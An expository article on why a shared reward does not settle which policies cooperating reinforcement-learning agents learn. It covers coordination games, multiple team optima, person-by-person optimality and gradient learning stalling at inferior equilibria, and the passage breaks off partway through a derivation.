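# Why a shared reward does not settle which policies cooperating agents should learn

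## Agents that share one reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, where the effect of each agent's action depends on what the others do. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, sort these environments by whether the agents' goals are shared, opposed, or partly overlapping. The simplest way to give agents a shared goal is to give them all the same reward. Designers often do this because scoring the whole team can be easier than working out what each agent contributed.

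Economists have studied teams with a single common payoff since the 1950s, under the name "team theory". The same model now applies to fleets of self-driving taxis, robots that push a box together, and groups of language models that divide a task.

### The basic terms on one table

Game theorists describe a one-off interaction by listing the agents, the actions open to each, and the payoff each agent receives for every combination of actions. Such a combination is called a joint action, written u = (u₁, …, uₙ), and rᵢ(u) is agent i's payoff. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines a common-payoff game as one in which rᵢ(u) = rⱼ(u) for every joint action u and every pair of agents i and j, so a single function r(u) gives every agent's payoff. The book's example is two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules. Each picks left or right, and both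 do well if they pick the same side and badly if they do not.

Agents share a reward only if their payoffs are identical, and symmetric goals don't guarantee this. In an example from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), two agents who both want a prize that only one can win have symmetric goals but are rivals, while two members of a team that wins or loses the prize together have a common interest.

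*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a small game that can illustrate all the definitions. Two agents each choose action a or action b, and both receive the number in the cell for their pair of actions.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 1 |

A *policy*, πᵢ, is the rule agent i uses to choose its action, and it may involve chance. In this game, one number describes each policy. Let p be the probability that agent 1 plays a, and q the probability that agent 2 does.

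A *joint policy*, π = (π₁, …, πₙ), is a list of policies, one for each agent. Here it is the pair (p, q).

A *product policy* is a joint policy in which the agents choose, and randomise, independently of one another, so that the probability of a joint action is a product: π(u) = π₁(u₁) × π₂(u₂). The expected reward is then

J(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq.

Independence restricts what the agents can do together. If each agent tosses its own fair coin to choose between a and b, their actions fail to match half the time and the expected reward is 0.75. If both agents watch a single coin and play a on heads and b on tails, they always match and the expected reward is 1.5. No choice of p and q reproduces that behaviour, because agents who randomise independently always match only if neither randomises at all. In programming terms, a product policy calls a random number generator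 once for each agent, whereas a correlated policy calls it once for the whole team (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*).

Agent i's *best response* to the other agents' fixed policies, π₋ᵢ, is any policy πᵢ that maximises J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ). For the table, the expected reward can be written as J = (1 − q) + p(3q − 1). If q is above 1/3, the reward rises with p, so agent 1 should always play a. If q is below 1/3, the reward falls with p, so agent 1 should always play b. If q is exactly 1/3, agent 1's choice makes no difference. Agent 1's best policy therefore depends on q.

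A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest: J(π) ≥ J(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative πᵢ′. Both agents playing a is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone takes the reward from 2 to 0. (Both playing b passes the same test, with a drop from 1 to 0.)

A *team optimum* is a joint policy π* with the highest possible reward, so J(π*) ≥ J(π) for every joint policy π. In the table, the team optimum is for both agents to play a, which gives a reward of 2.

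Every team optimum is a Nash equilibrium. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) traces this observation to the team theorists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner. If an agent could gain by changing its policy alone, the team would gain too, because there is only one reward, so the original joint policy could not have been optimal. Some Nash equilibria are not team optima, such as both agents playing b.

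### Decisions in sequence

Most tasks take more than one decision, and no agent sees everything that matters. The standard model for such tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The version in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) has a set of agents, a set of states with a probability distribution over the starting state, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, and three functions. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action. The reward function R(s, u) gives the single number that the whole team receives for taking joint action u in state s. The observation function gives the probability of what the agents will see next. The horizon H is the number of steps in the process, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and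 1, determines how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.

A step goes as follows. Each agent chooses an action on the basis of its own history hᵢ, the record of what it has itself seen and done. The actions take effect together, the state changes, the team receives its reward, and each agent gets a new private observation. A policy is now a rule πᵢ(uᵢ | hᵢ) from an agent's own history to a probability for each action. The joint policy is again a product, with one factor per agent, because no agent can condition on a history it has not seen. The team's objective is the expected return,

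J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, the sum runs to the horizon, and the expectation E averages over all the chance in the world, the observations and the policies.

The earlier definitions of best response, Nash equilibrium and team optimum still apply, because they refer only to policies and to J. Emmons and colleagues note that one can write any Dec-POMDP as a one-off game by treating a complete contingency plan, with an action for every history that might arise, as a single action. This game still has a table in principle, but the table is very large even for small problems. With two agents, two actions each, two possible observations per step and three steps, each agent has seven histories to plan for and hence 2⁷ = 128 deterministic plans, so the table has 16,384 cells.

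Researchers now use the model for teams of language models. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) treat a prompt as an observation and a whole generated response, including any message to a teammate, as an action. In one task, set in the video game Minecraft, two agents start on opposite sides of a damaged gap and have to build a safe crossing. Each sees only its local surroundings and the messages it receives, and both get the same joint reward.

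### One controller or several agents

Because the agents in a common-payoff game all want the same thing, the team can be treated as a single agent whose action is the whole joint action. In the two-by-two table, this central controller chooses a probability for each of the four cells. Its expected reward is 2x_aa + x_bb, where x_aa is the probability it gives to both playing a and x_bb the probability it gives to both playing b, so it puts all the probability on the cell worth 2. Separate agents cannot set the cell probabilities directly. Each sets only its own p or q, and the cell they reach depends on both agents' choices.

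When the agents also see different things, deciding separately can lower their reward even under the best possible plan. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two rescuers. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. The team scores 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the empty one, and a penalty if they split up. A controller that sees both signals sends both rescuers to the indicated door when the signals agree, picks one door for both when they disagree, and scores 6 on average. Rescuers who each see only their own signal score less, by an amount that depends on the penalty.

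| Penalty for splitting up | Central controller | Best separate policies | What the separate rescuers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.00 | 5.36 | Each follows its own signal |
| 20 | 6.00 | 0 | Both ignore their signals and enter one door fixed in advance |

The signals are equally accurate in both rows. With the higher penalty, rescuers who follow their signals average −0.4 because the signals disagree 32% of the time, so separate agents do best by ignoring their signals.

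Separation also makes good plans much harder to find. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved this in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* with a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two squares of a large grid at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the two tiles could not both belong to one consistent tiling of the grid. A controller that saw both squares would need only two tiles that fit. Agents that see one square each can be sure of never losing only if their policies contain the same complete and correct tiling, since either agent might have to answer for any square. Finding such a tiling is among the hardest problems in the class NEXP, so no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. Exact methods probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas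 exponential time is enough for a single agent with partial observation. These results concern exact solutions in the worst case, and practical methods use approximations, but the results do rule out any efficient general translation of a team problem into a problem for one agent.

Amato classifies the field's methods by whether agents train together and whether they act together. Under centralised training and execution, a single learner controls every agent, which requires fast and reliable communication for as long as the system runs. Under decentralised training and execution, each agent learns alone from its own experience. In the most common arrangement, agents train together, with access to anything that helps, including one another's policies and the true state of the world, and then each acts alone on its own history. Chen and colleagues train their language models this way. During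 training, a central critic estimates the team's future reward using information from all the agents. After training, the models run without the critic, and each acts on what it has seen and received.

Agents that train together can adapt their policies to one another, but those policies are not guaranteed to work with agents they did not train with.

### Why sharing the reward looks like enough

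The best-known problem in game theory comes from conflicts of interest, which a shared reward removes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents who cooperate earn 3 each, two who defect earn 1 each, and an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves its partner with 0. Defection pays more whatever the partner does, so both defect and earn 1. If each agent instead receives the sum of the two payoffs, each gets 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one defects, and 2 when both defect. Cooperation is then the best response to either action, and the only equilibrium is the team optimum. Agents with the same reward have no reason to cheat each other and nothing to bargain over. They also can't disagree about which outcome is best, because all team optima of a common-payoff game pay the same. Shoham and Leyton-Brown write that the agents' "sole challenge is to coordinate".

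*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* ranks failures among agents with the same objectives as the simplest kind of cooperation failure. It says we can reasonably expect them to diminish as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, though they may still pose risks in the near term. This might suggest that the challenge is minor and needs only more computing power and better search. If so, a designer who has chosen the right reward can train the team until J stops rising, then use J to measure how well the agents cooperate.

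J is the return of agents that learned with one another. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) labels it the self-play objective, and its value for a trained team is the team's self-play score. Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Here, the measure is the self-play score.

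## Why several policy combinations can all be best

The simplest game with several team optima gives two agents a shared reward of 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. If the actions are a and b, both playing a and both playing b are optimal, and neither agent has any reason to prefer one to the other. If the reward for both playing a were 2 instead, that would be the only optimum.

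| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 1 |

Let p again be the probability that agent 1 plays a, and q the probability that agent 2 does. The expected reward is the probability that they match:

J(p, q) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For a fixed q, this equals (1 − q) + p(2q − 1), so agent 1 should always play a if q is above 1/2 and always play b if it is below. If q is exactly 1/2, every p does equally well. Agent 2's best response to p follows the same rule.

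At a Nash equilibrium, each of the two numbers is a best response to the other. If one agent always plays a, the other should too, so (1, 1) is an equilibrium, and so is (0, 0) by the same reasoning. In any other equilibrium, at least one agent randomises. That agent must be indifferent between its actions, which requires its partner to play a exactly half the time. The partner is then randomising too, so the first agent must also play a half the time, and the only other equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2). The first two equilibria are worth 1 and the third is worth 1/2.

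*Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013; first presented in 1996) describes a version of this game in which two agents each go left or right and earn 1 if they end up in the same place. In one variant, each agent ends up on the wrong side 10% of the time. Agents that aim for the same side then meet with probability 0.82, and agents that aim for different sides meet with probability 0.18. The noise lowers the expected reward for coordinating, but each agent's best response still switches sides when the probability that the other aims left crosses 1/2, so the same three equilibria remain.

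Agents that need to do different things face the same problem. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, two taxis serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if both make the same trip. The taxis can split up in two ways. If each instead chooses its trip by tossing its own coin, the average payoff is 1.5. This is also an equilibrium, because neither taxi can improve the average while the other is tossing a coin.

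### Good solutions that do not mix

Suppose agent 1 follows its part of the first solution and agent 2 follows its part of the second. Then agent 1 always plays a, agent 2 always plays b, and the reward is 0, which is less than at any of the three equilibria. Each policy is part of a team optimum, so examining either one alone would not reveal a fault.

Game theorists call equilibria *interchangeable* if every such recombination of their parts is again an equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, equilibria are always interchangeable. Let v(x, y) be the payoff to agent 1, which agent 2 wants to keep low, and let (x, y) and (x′, y′) both be equilibria. Then

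v(x, y) ≥ v(x′, y) ≥ v(x′, y′) ≥ v(x, y′) ≥ v(x, y).

The first and third steps hold because agent 1 cannot raise the payoff by switching alone, and the second and fourth because agent 2 cannot lower it. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. The recombined pair (x, y′) is also an equilibrium, because agent 1 can get at most v(x′, y′) against y′, agent 2 can push the payoff no lower than v(x, y) against x, and v(x, y′) equals both. A player can therefore learn one equilibrium strategy for such a game and use it without loss against an opponent who learned a different one.

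With a common payoff, agent 2 also wants to maximize J, so two of the inequalities reverse. This gives J(x, y) ≥ J(x′, y) and J(x′, y′) ≥ J(x′, y), which bound the recombined pair's payoff from above but not from below. The zero-sum game closest to the matching game is matching pennies, which Garrido-Merchán uses as a standard example. In it, one agent wants to match and the other wants to differ. In its only equilibrium, each agent chooses by a fair coin flip. The same pair of policies is the worst of the matching game's three equilibria.

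Some ties in a common-payoff game are harmless. Boutilier considers giving one agent a third action that has the same effect as going right. If its partner goes right, the agent can go right, use the new action, or choose between the two at random, and the team still does as well as possible. In general, ties are harmless if each agent has a set of good actions and every combination drawn from those sets is optimal. The matching game doesn't meet this condition, because action a is good only if the partner also plays a, and action b only if the partner also plays b.

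More conventions and more agents make a match less likely. Suppose n agents each choose from the same k actions and earn 1 only if they all choose the same one. If each picks at random, the first agent can choose anything, and each of the other n − 1 agents has a 1/k chance of matching it. The team therefore succeeds with probability (1/k)ⁿ⁻¹ = k¹⁻ⁿ.

| | 2 agents | 3 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
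| **2 conventions** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| **10 conventions** | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/10,000 |

A bias helps only if the agents share it. If two agents each play action a 90% of the time, they match with probability 0.82. If one favours a and the other favours action b equally strongly, they match with probability 0.18, which is worse than the 0.5 they would get by choosing by coin toss.

As the number of actions increases, the number of equilibria grows much faster than the number of conventions. If two agents both randomise evenly over the same set of actions, every action in the set matches equally often and an action outside it never matches, so neither agent can gain by changing alone. With k actions there are 2ᵏ − 1 such sets. A game with ten actions therefore has 1,023 equilibria, of which ten are team optima.

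### Person-by-person optimality

Every team optimum is a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that could gain by switching alone would raise the whole team's reward. But a Nash equilibrium need not be a team optimum, because it only has to do at least as well as the joint policies that differ from it in one agent's part. The pair of fair coins is one counterexample. A starker one has four agents and two conventions, a and b. If two agents play a and two play b, the reward is 0, and any single switch produces a three-to-one split that also earns 0, so the team is at a Nash equilibrium with the lowest reward in the game.

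This result comes from team theory. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, proposed studying organisations step by step, starting with a particularly simple form. Radner and Marschak (1955) developed the mathematics in *Team Decision Problems*, a working paper published in a journal in 1962. Team theorists call a joint policy *person-by-person optimal* if no member can improve the team's result by changing only their own policy. Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, treat the term as a synonym for Nash equilibrium.

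Person-by-person optimality is useful because it is much easier to check than team optimality. If two agents each have 128 deterministic plans, checking a pair of plans for person-by-person optimality requires comparing it with 127 alternatives for each agent, or 254 in all, while checking it for team optimality requires comparing it with the other 16,383 pairs. Radner found conditions under which person-by-person optimality guarantees team optimality.

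Radner's theorem concerns static teams, in which no agent's action affects what another agent observes. Team theorists usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. In the version that Yüksel and Saldi present, the actions are real numbers or lists of them, and the cost is a smooth, convex function of all the actions together. A function is convex if its value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. Under some technical conditions, a joint policy is a team optimum if no agent can lower the expected cost to first order by changing its own policy alone. If the cost is strictly convex, there is only one team optimum. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) notes that one of Radner's technical conditions, local finiteness, rules out some applications, and that Krainak and colleagues later relaxed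 it.

Both smoothness and convexity matter. Suppose two robots carry a beam, one at each end, and have to bring both ends to position 0. Let the ends be at x and y, and let the cost be 2|x − y| + |x + y|, which penalizes tilting the beam heavily. This function is convex but has sharp creases. With both ends at 1, the cost is 2. A robot that moves back alone by a small distance d lowers the second term by d but raises the first by 2d, so neither robot should move alone, although together they could reach a cost of 0. If the absolute values are replaced by squares, the cost with both ends at 1 is 4, and a robot that moves back alone by 0.1 lowers it to 3.63, because the slight tilt adds only 0.02. The robots then have a reason to keep moving until both ends reach 0.

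The matching game fails the convexity condition. If the cost is 1 − J, it is 0 at each convention and 1/2 halfway between them. This is typical of choices between discrete actions. In any two-by-two common-payoff game where the value of one agent's choice depends on the other's, J contains a pq term, and this term makes the condition fail.

Convexity does not always remove the ties either. Suppose two people choose meeting points x and y on a road and share a cost of (x − y)². This cost is smooth and convex, so by Radner's theorem every equilibrium is a team optimum. But every pair with x = y is an equilibrium, and a person who goes to 0 will miss a partner who goes to 1. Strict convexity guarantees that separately chosen parts will fit, because it leaves a single optimum.

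Later work extended these results to some teams that act over time. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) shows that, under convexity conditions, person-by-person optimality implies team optimality when the state changes continuously with random noise. Yüksel and Saldi caution that convexity is generally hard to establish and that the known conditions for it are restrictive.

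### Boutilier's coordination problem

Boutilier's agents know the game they are playing, so each can work out the expected value of every joint action and list those with the highest value, which Boutilier calls optimal joint actions, or OJAs. Boutilier then asks, "how do they decide which OJA to adopt?" The coordination problem, in this formulation, is to ensure that the agents' individually chosen actions together form an OJA. More computation won't help, because both agents already have the same full list.

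A central controller avoids this problem because it can pick any of the best policy combinations and its agents will match. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a common-payoff game as a single decision over joint actions keeps the optimal value but loses information about which optimum each agent will select.

Boutilier sorts the remedies into communication, conventions that a designer imposes, and learning through repeated play. In a simple version of the learning, each agent counts how often its partner has gone left and right, starting from one imaginary observation of each, and plays a best response to those frequencies. At first the counts are equal, so both agents choose at random. If their choices match, both agents' counts favour that action and they repeat it forever. If their choices differ, each agent switches to the other's last action, so they differ again. Their counts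 are then equal, and they choose at random once more. The chance that they are still uncoordinated halves every two rounds.

Repeated play solves the problem for these two agents, but the convention they settle on is random. Two pairs that learn separately have an even chance of learning different conventions.

An agent also needs to know when a convention is in force. Boutilier warns against letting each agent judge this from private information, because the agents might settle on different conventions and never reconsider. Boutilier instead proposes relying on what both agents can see. If both end up on the left, "both go left" is the most likely explanation among the optimal joint actions, and each agent knows that the other can draw the same conclusion. They go left from then on, even if both had tried to go right and ended up on the left by chance. The method fails if two optimal joint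 actions lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, because the agents then can't tell the two apart from what they observe.

In a longer task, an unsolved coordination problem also affects earlier decisions. Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* breaks such a task into one small game for each state, where the payoffs are the long-run values of the outcomes. Those values depend on whether the agents will coordinate later. Suppose a door leads to a single matching game with a reward of 10 for a match and 0 for a miss, and staying outside gives a reward of 6. Agents should go through the door if they have a convention, but stay outside if they would have to guess, because they could then expect only 5 from the game. Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* accounts for this by adding the state of the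 agents' coordination mechanism to the state of the world, so that a situation can have one value before the agents have a convention and another afterwards.

### Breaking ties by changing the reward

A designer could try to remove the ties by making the reward more precise. Suppose the reward when both agents play a rises to 1.01 and the rest of the table stays the same. There is now one team optimum, and the agents will match if each computes it and expects the other to do the same. But both playing b is still an equilibrium. Playing a is better only if 1.01q > 1 − q, where q is the probability that the partner plays a. This requires q to be above about 0.498, so an agent whose partner usually plays b should still play b. The bonus therefore helps agents that reason from the reward table but makes almost no difference to agents that respond to their partners' habits.

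To add such a bonus, the designer has to know that the tie exists. This is easy to see in a table with four cells. In a Dec-POMDP, the tied alternatives are entire joint policies, often related by a symmetry of the task, and the designer would need to find them in a table too large to write down.

Rewarding one kind of mismatch can make coordination harder, even when the best outcomes remain tied. In another of Boutilier's games, agents A and B earn 4 if they both go left or both go right, 1 if A goes left and B goes right, and 0 if A goes right and B goes left. If each agent thinks the other is equally likely to go either way, A prefers left and B prefers right, so they fail to match. With the counting rule described above, they miss five times in a row and get their first chance to match in the sixth round, whereas in the plain matching game they start out indifferent and have an even chance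 of matching in the first.

The change also has to be the same for every agent. If one developer adds 0.01 to the reward when both agents play a, and another adds 0.01 when both play b, each agent faces a game with a single optimum, but the two agents fail every time they meet. If n developers each favour one of k conventions at random, their agents match with probability k¹⁻ⁿ, the same as agents that guess, because the developers are now making the arbitrary choice without coordinating.

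A difference in the task itself can break a tie between policy combinations. In another version of the taxi game from Emmons and colleagues, one taxi has a permit only for the work entrance and the other only for the home entrance. One of the two ways to split up now gives a reward of 0, so a single optimum remains, and anyone who models the task correctly will find it.

One learning system can also set the rewards of the others. Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, give the task reward only to a "manager", whose messages determine the rewards of its "workers". In one experiment, a speaker sees which of 12 landmarks is the target, and a listener has to go there. If the speaker has one signal for each landmark, there are 12! = 479,001,600 equally good codes. Ahilan and Dayan fix the code in advance by making the listener's reward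 for each message depend on its distance from a particular landmark. The speaker learned to name the right target every time, and the pair did much better than agents trained on the shared reward with two standard methods. Some of the gain may have come from training the listener before the speaker started to learn, or from making the speaker hold each message for eight steps. A listener trained with a different code from the speaker's would go to the wrong landmark.

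## Where gradient learning stops

Most reinforcement learning programs improve a policy in small steps rather than working out a best response and switching to it. They estimate the gradient of the expected reward, which gives how fast the reward would change with each probability in the policy, and adjust the policy slightly in the direction that increases the reward. When several agents learn this way, each adjusts its own policy and treats the others' as fixed. Learning stops at a *stationary point*, a joint policy at which no small change by one agent raises the reward to first order.

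The game that pays 2 if both agents play a and 1 if both play b has a single team optimum, so there is no tie to break. Zhang and colleagues use it to show that gradient learning can fail anyway. The expected reward is J(p, q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq, and the two parts of its gradient are

∂J/∂p = 3q − 1 and ∂J/∂q = 3p − 1.

Each agent therefore moves gradually towards its current best response. Both parts are zero only at (1/3, 1/3), where the reward is 2/3. The shape of the landscape around this point is easier to see in the form

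J = 2/3 + 3(p − 1/3)(q − 1/3).

The reward goes up if both probabilities rise or both fall, because the product is then positive, and it goes down if one rises and the other falls. A stationary point with both uphill and downhill directions is a *saddle point*.

The other two stationary points are the corners (1, 1) and (0, 0). At (0, 0) both parts of the gradient are −1, which favors lowering each agent's probability of playing action a, but that probability is already 0. The reward there is 1, and it drops if either or both agents start to play action a occasionally. The corner is therefore a local maximum, although a distant joint policy earns 2.

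### Which starting points lead to the worse corner

The sum and the difference of the two probabilities behave very simply. Let s = p + q − 2/3 and d = p − q. If the agents take very small steps, then

ds/dt = 3s and dd/dt = −3d.

The difference between p and q shrinks, so the agents become more alike. Their sum moves away from 2/3, and s never changes sign, even when p or q reaches its limit at 0 or 1. A pair that starts with p + q below 2/3 ends at (0, 0), and a pair that starts above it ends at (1, 1).

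The starting points below the line form a right triangle with two sides of length 2/3, so they cover ½ × (2/3)² = 2/9 of the square. If the starting probabilities are uniformly random, 22% of pairs learn the worse solution, and the average reward after learning is 16/9, or about 1.78. In some of the pairs that learn the worse solution, one agent initially favours the better action, a. For example, from (0.6, 0.05), agent 1 moves towards b slightly faster than agent 2 moves towards a, and both end up playing b. Agents that start by choosing each action with equal probability, at (1/2, 1/2), are above the line and learn the better solution.

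A *basin of attraction* is a set of starting points that lead to the same end. If the reward for both playing a is w instead of 2, with w at least 1, the same calculation gives the worse corner a basin covering 2/(w + 1)² of the square. That is half the square when the rewards are equal and 2% when w is 9, so in these games the basin shrinks as the reward lost by ending there grows. Penalties for mismatches can reverse that pattern.

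The basin also depends on the learning rule. Under *replicator dynamics*, the small-step limit of the standard multiplicative weights rule, an agent changes its probability at the rate above multiplied by p(1 − p), so an agent that almost never plays an action is slow to take it up. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) report a basin of 0.2636 for the worse equilibrium in a similar game with costs of 1 and 2. The value is the same in the 2/1 game, where the basin's boundary is now the curve through (1/3, 1/3) on which p(1 − p)² = q(1 − q)² and p ≠ q except at that point. From (0.8, 0.02), plain gradient ascent reaches the better corner, but replicator dynamics reaches the worse one because agent 2 takes up a so slowly that agent 1 abandons it first.

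For replicator dynamics, *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) uses the payoffs to derive a test that certifies that a starting point leads to a particular equilibrium. In two-action coordination games the certified region is the whole basin, but in larger games it may be only part of it. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) studies the family of games with payoffs w and 1, and compares the best possible reward with the average reward that learning reaches from random starts. In the worst case over w, the ratio of the best reward to this average is between about 1.15 and 1.21. The ratio of the best reward to the reward at the worst equilibrium has no upper limit, because w can be arbitrarily large. So with two agents, two actions and no penalties, learning can still end at the worse equilibrium,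 but the average loss is modest.

The better solution is harder to reach with more agents. Suppose n agents each receive a reward of 2 when all play a, 1 when all play b and 0 otherwise. If all start with the same probability p of playing a, they move towards a only if 2pⁿ⁻¹ exceeds (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The threshold for p is 1/3 for two agents, 0.41 for three and 0.48 for eleven, and it approaches 1/2 as the team grows. A large team that starts out slightly more likely to play b will therefore learn b, even though a gives twice the reward.

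### Why a central controller has no such trap

The central controller's reward, 2x_aa + x_bb, is linear in the probabilities of the joint actions. If the controller starts with all its probability on both agents playing b, it can move a tenth of it directly to both playing a, which raises the reward from 1 to 1.1. Each further tenth it moves adds another 0.1, and the reward has no local maximum below the global maximum of 2.

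Separate agents cannot make that transfer. If each starts playing a 10% of the time, they both play a only 1% of the time and mismatch 18% of the time, and the reward falls to 0.83. As they increase p and q together, the reward falls until both reach 1/3 and returns to 1 only when both reach 2/3. Product policies always satisfy x_aa × x_bb = x_ab × x_ba, so they cannot mix the two good joint actions without also producing mismatches. The reward is linear in the joint distribution and in each agent's policy when the other's is fixed, but not in the two policies together.

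The same problem occurs in tasks with several steps. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, each agent can stay at its base and earn 1 per step, or go to a second location and earn nothing while it waits there. If both are at the second location, each has a 90% chance of moving on to a third, where it earns 10. The team averages 6.18 per step if both agents always set out and 1.87 if both always try to stay. When both almost always try to stay, an agent that sets out a little more often usually waits alone. The lost reward grows in proportion to the change, while the chance of a meeting depends on the product of two small probabilities, so gradient learning takes both agents back to base.

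One remedy is to have the agents learn with a joint distribution. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2026 method by DeWeese and Qu that learns a probability distribution over whole deterministic policies, draws one, holds it fixed for several steps and then draws again. Its guarantee for the final policy is relative to the best deterministic policy in the permitted class, and the remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. In the 2/1 game, the distribution would cover the four joint actions, and the landscape over those actions has no trap. But the agents must share each draw during training, and the number of joint policies grows exponentially with the size of the team.

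### What the theorems guarantee

*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves general versions of these facts for tasks with many states and discounted rewards. It assumes that states and actions are finite, every agent sees the full state, and each policy is a table with a separate probability for each action in each state. It also assumes that every joint policy visits every state with positive probability. Under these assumptions, the stationary points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

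Gradient learning can stop at a poor policy when the agent never visits some states. Suppose a robot can stay in a corridor for a reward of 1 or enter a room with two buttons, one worth 5 and one worth 0. If it never enters, and would press the worthless button if it did, learning stops because entering would lower the reward and changing the button has no effect while the robot stays outside. If the robot sometimes starts inside the room, it learns to press the button worth 5 and then learns to enter.

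The proof rests on a property called *gradient domination*. For each agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

J(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − J(π) ≤ M × max (π̄ᵢ − πᵢ) · ∇ᵢJ(π),

where the maximum runs over all policies π̄ᵢ that the agent could adopt. The left side is the actual gain from switching to πᵢ′. The right side is the largest gain that the gradient predicts for any switch, multiplied by a number M that depends on how differently the old and new policies visit the states. If the gradient predicts no gain, there is none, however large a change the agent considers.

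For a single agent, this rules out every stationary point that is not a global optimum. With several agents, the inequality holds for each one only while the others' policies stay fixed. At (0, 0) in the 2/1 game, it shows that neither agent can gain by switching alone, but it does not cover the gain of 1 that they could make by switching together.

Separate learners need far fewer steps than a central controller, but they reach only an approximate equilibrium, while the controller reaches a near-optimal policy. For games with a shared reward, the number of steps sufficient to bring the root-mean-square Nash gap over the run below ε grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, divided by ε². The corresponding bound for a central controller grows with the product of those counts. With ten agents and five actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is 9,765,625. If the agents have to estimate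 their gradients from experience, the bound on the number of samples still grows linearly with the number of agents, but it also grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the permitted gap multiplies it by 64.

The same work classifies two kinds of equilibrium, provided the reward is not constant. An equilibrium is *strict* if any agent that switches alone does worse, and strict equilibria are exactly the strict local maxima of J. An equilibrium is *fully mixed* if every agent gives every action some probability in every state, and these are all saddle points. In the 2/1 game, the corners are strict and (1/3, 1/3) is fully mixed. Gradient learning converges to a strict equilibrium from any starting point close enough to it, and the distance within which this is guaranteed is larger if a wrong action loses more reward.

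Some equilibria are neither strict nor fully mixed, such as the two-against-two split in the four-agent matching game. The gradient there is zero, but the reward is at its minimum, so after almost any disturbance, gradient learning moves the agents toward higher reward. They leave slowly because the gradient near the split is small. If each agent deviates 1% of the time, each component of the gradient has a magnitude of only about 0.01.

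Piliouras and colleagues note that standard gradient methods almost always avoid strict saddles, saddle points where the landscape curves uphill in some direction. They also point out that the equilibrium conditions at a fully mixed point contain no information about whether the agents' interests agree. If agent 2 in the 2/1 game wanted to minimise J, both agents would still be indifferent at (1/3, 1/3), so it would remain an equilibrium. Gradient learning would then circle the point instead of leaving it for a corner.

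*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) shows that when each agent has its own smooth cost function, gradient learning can cycle, or settle at a point where an agent could still gain by changing its strategy alone. A shared reward prevents the cycles because all the agents climb the same function. They reliably find an equilibrium, but the theorems don't guarantee that it will be the best one.

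Gradient learning can become faster and still stop at an inferior policy. With a shared reward, each agent's gradient estimate includes noise from everyone else's actions, and the noise grows with the team. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) reduce this noise with guidance from an engineering model of the system, such as the ideal load on each server. Teams of up to 1,500 agents learned cloud scheduling and power dispatch within ten episodes on average. Yang and Liu also prove that, under their assumptions, the guidance leaves the stationary points of the original objective unchanged. This eases the worry that guidance will distort the task, but it also means that any inferior stationary points remain.

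### Stationary points that are not equilibria

The equivalence between stationary points and equilibria fails when agents cannot see the full state. Zhang and colleagues prove this with an agent that always receives the same observation and chooses left with probability p. A hidden marker is at L, M or R. Moving left takes it one place towards L, moving right takes it one place towards R, and it stays put if it is already at the end. The team earns 1 whenever the marker is at either end. In the long run,

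J(p) = 1 − p(1 − p)/(1 − p + p²).

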